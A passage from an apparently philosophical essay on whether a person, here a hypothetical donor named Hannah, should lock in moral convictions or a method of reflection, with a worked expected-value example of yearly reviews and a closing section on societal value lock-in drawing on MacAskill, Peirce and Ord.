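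If Hannah followed this example, she could give 10% for the next five years as steadily as if she had no doubts, while admitting to anyone who asked that she might be wrong. She would get most of the benefits of acting, though perhaps less motivation. But a provisional morality offers little protection against drift. Descartes counted promises that limit one's freedom among the excesses he wanted to avoid, because he hoped to improve his judgment and thought it would be a serious mistake to bind himself to something he might later stop thinking good. He did accept vows as a remedy for inconstant minds, and the evidence that people predict their own drift badly suggests that Hannah may need a vow.

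A person can also settle on a method of reflection instead of an answer. Gloor distinguishes between goals specified directly, such as "Help strangers as much as neighbours", and goals specified indirectly, such as "Do whatever I would conclude after hearing the best case on both sides and thinking about it for three years". Someone who protects an indirect goal locks in a way of reaching a view rather than the view itself, but she has still settled which process to trust.

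For Hannah, the great advantage of fixing a method is that it can discriminate. Suppose she resolves to change her mind only at a yearly review of the arguments on both sides. In the illustration above, suppose a sound correction has an 80% chance of surviving the review, while a change that comes only from office life has a 30% chance. The value of reflecting is then

0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 − 2 = 8 − 1.8 − 2 = 4.2

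She might try to be safer by requiring two reviews in a row to agree. If the reviews were independent, 64% of corrections would survive and only 9% of corruption:

0.64 × 10 − 0.09 × 6 − 2 = 6.4 − 0.54 − 2 ≈ 3.9

Past a certain point, more caution mainly blocks good changes. The second review does slightly more harm than good, even without counting the extra year. These figures also overstate how much it would catch, because the colleagues who influenced her before the first review would still be there at the second.

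A method can also be wrong, as with the young man from the strict sect, whose method was to ask his elders. Hannah could revise hers, but she would need a rule for doing so, and if that rule were too loose, she could easily change the answer by changing the method. A method is also less inspiring to live for than a child who needs medicine. She might combine the two by directly guarding her wish to help other people and using her yearly reviews to decide how much strangers count and which of them to help.

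### When a whole society settles

Societies can settle moral questions too. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses the term "value lock-in" for an event that causes one set of values to last an extremely long time. One of his examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty favoured Confucianism, which then dominated for most of the next two thousand years. He thinks advanced AI could make values last even longer, because software can copy itself exactly and doesn't die.

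Hannah's conviction is much easier to reverse. People around her disagree and can tell her so, and nobody punishes her for changing her mind. If she never does, her influence mostly ends with her life, and other people can correct her mistakes. A government that enforces one moral view can silence the people who would notice the flaws in that view. Peirce recognised this danger in his second way of fixing belief, the method of authority. Under this method, a state does for everyone what the tenacious person does for himself. He expected it to last longer than tenacity, because people under it meet fewer others who think differently.

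For this reason, someone could sensibly defend personal convictions and still want society to keep its options open. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from immediate catastrophe, it should spend a long time reflecting on its values before doing anything irreversible. But people would first have to agree on how to reflect. Wei Dai doubts they can without a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy itself works, and the result would have to convince everyone. Gloor also argues that, in practice, whoever proposed a method would have to persuade the public that it was fair, and many people would suspect them of choosing the one that favoured their own values.
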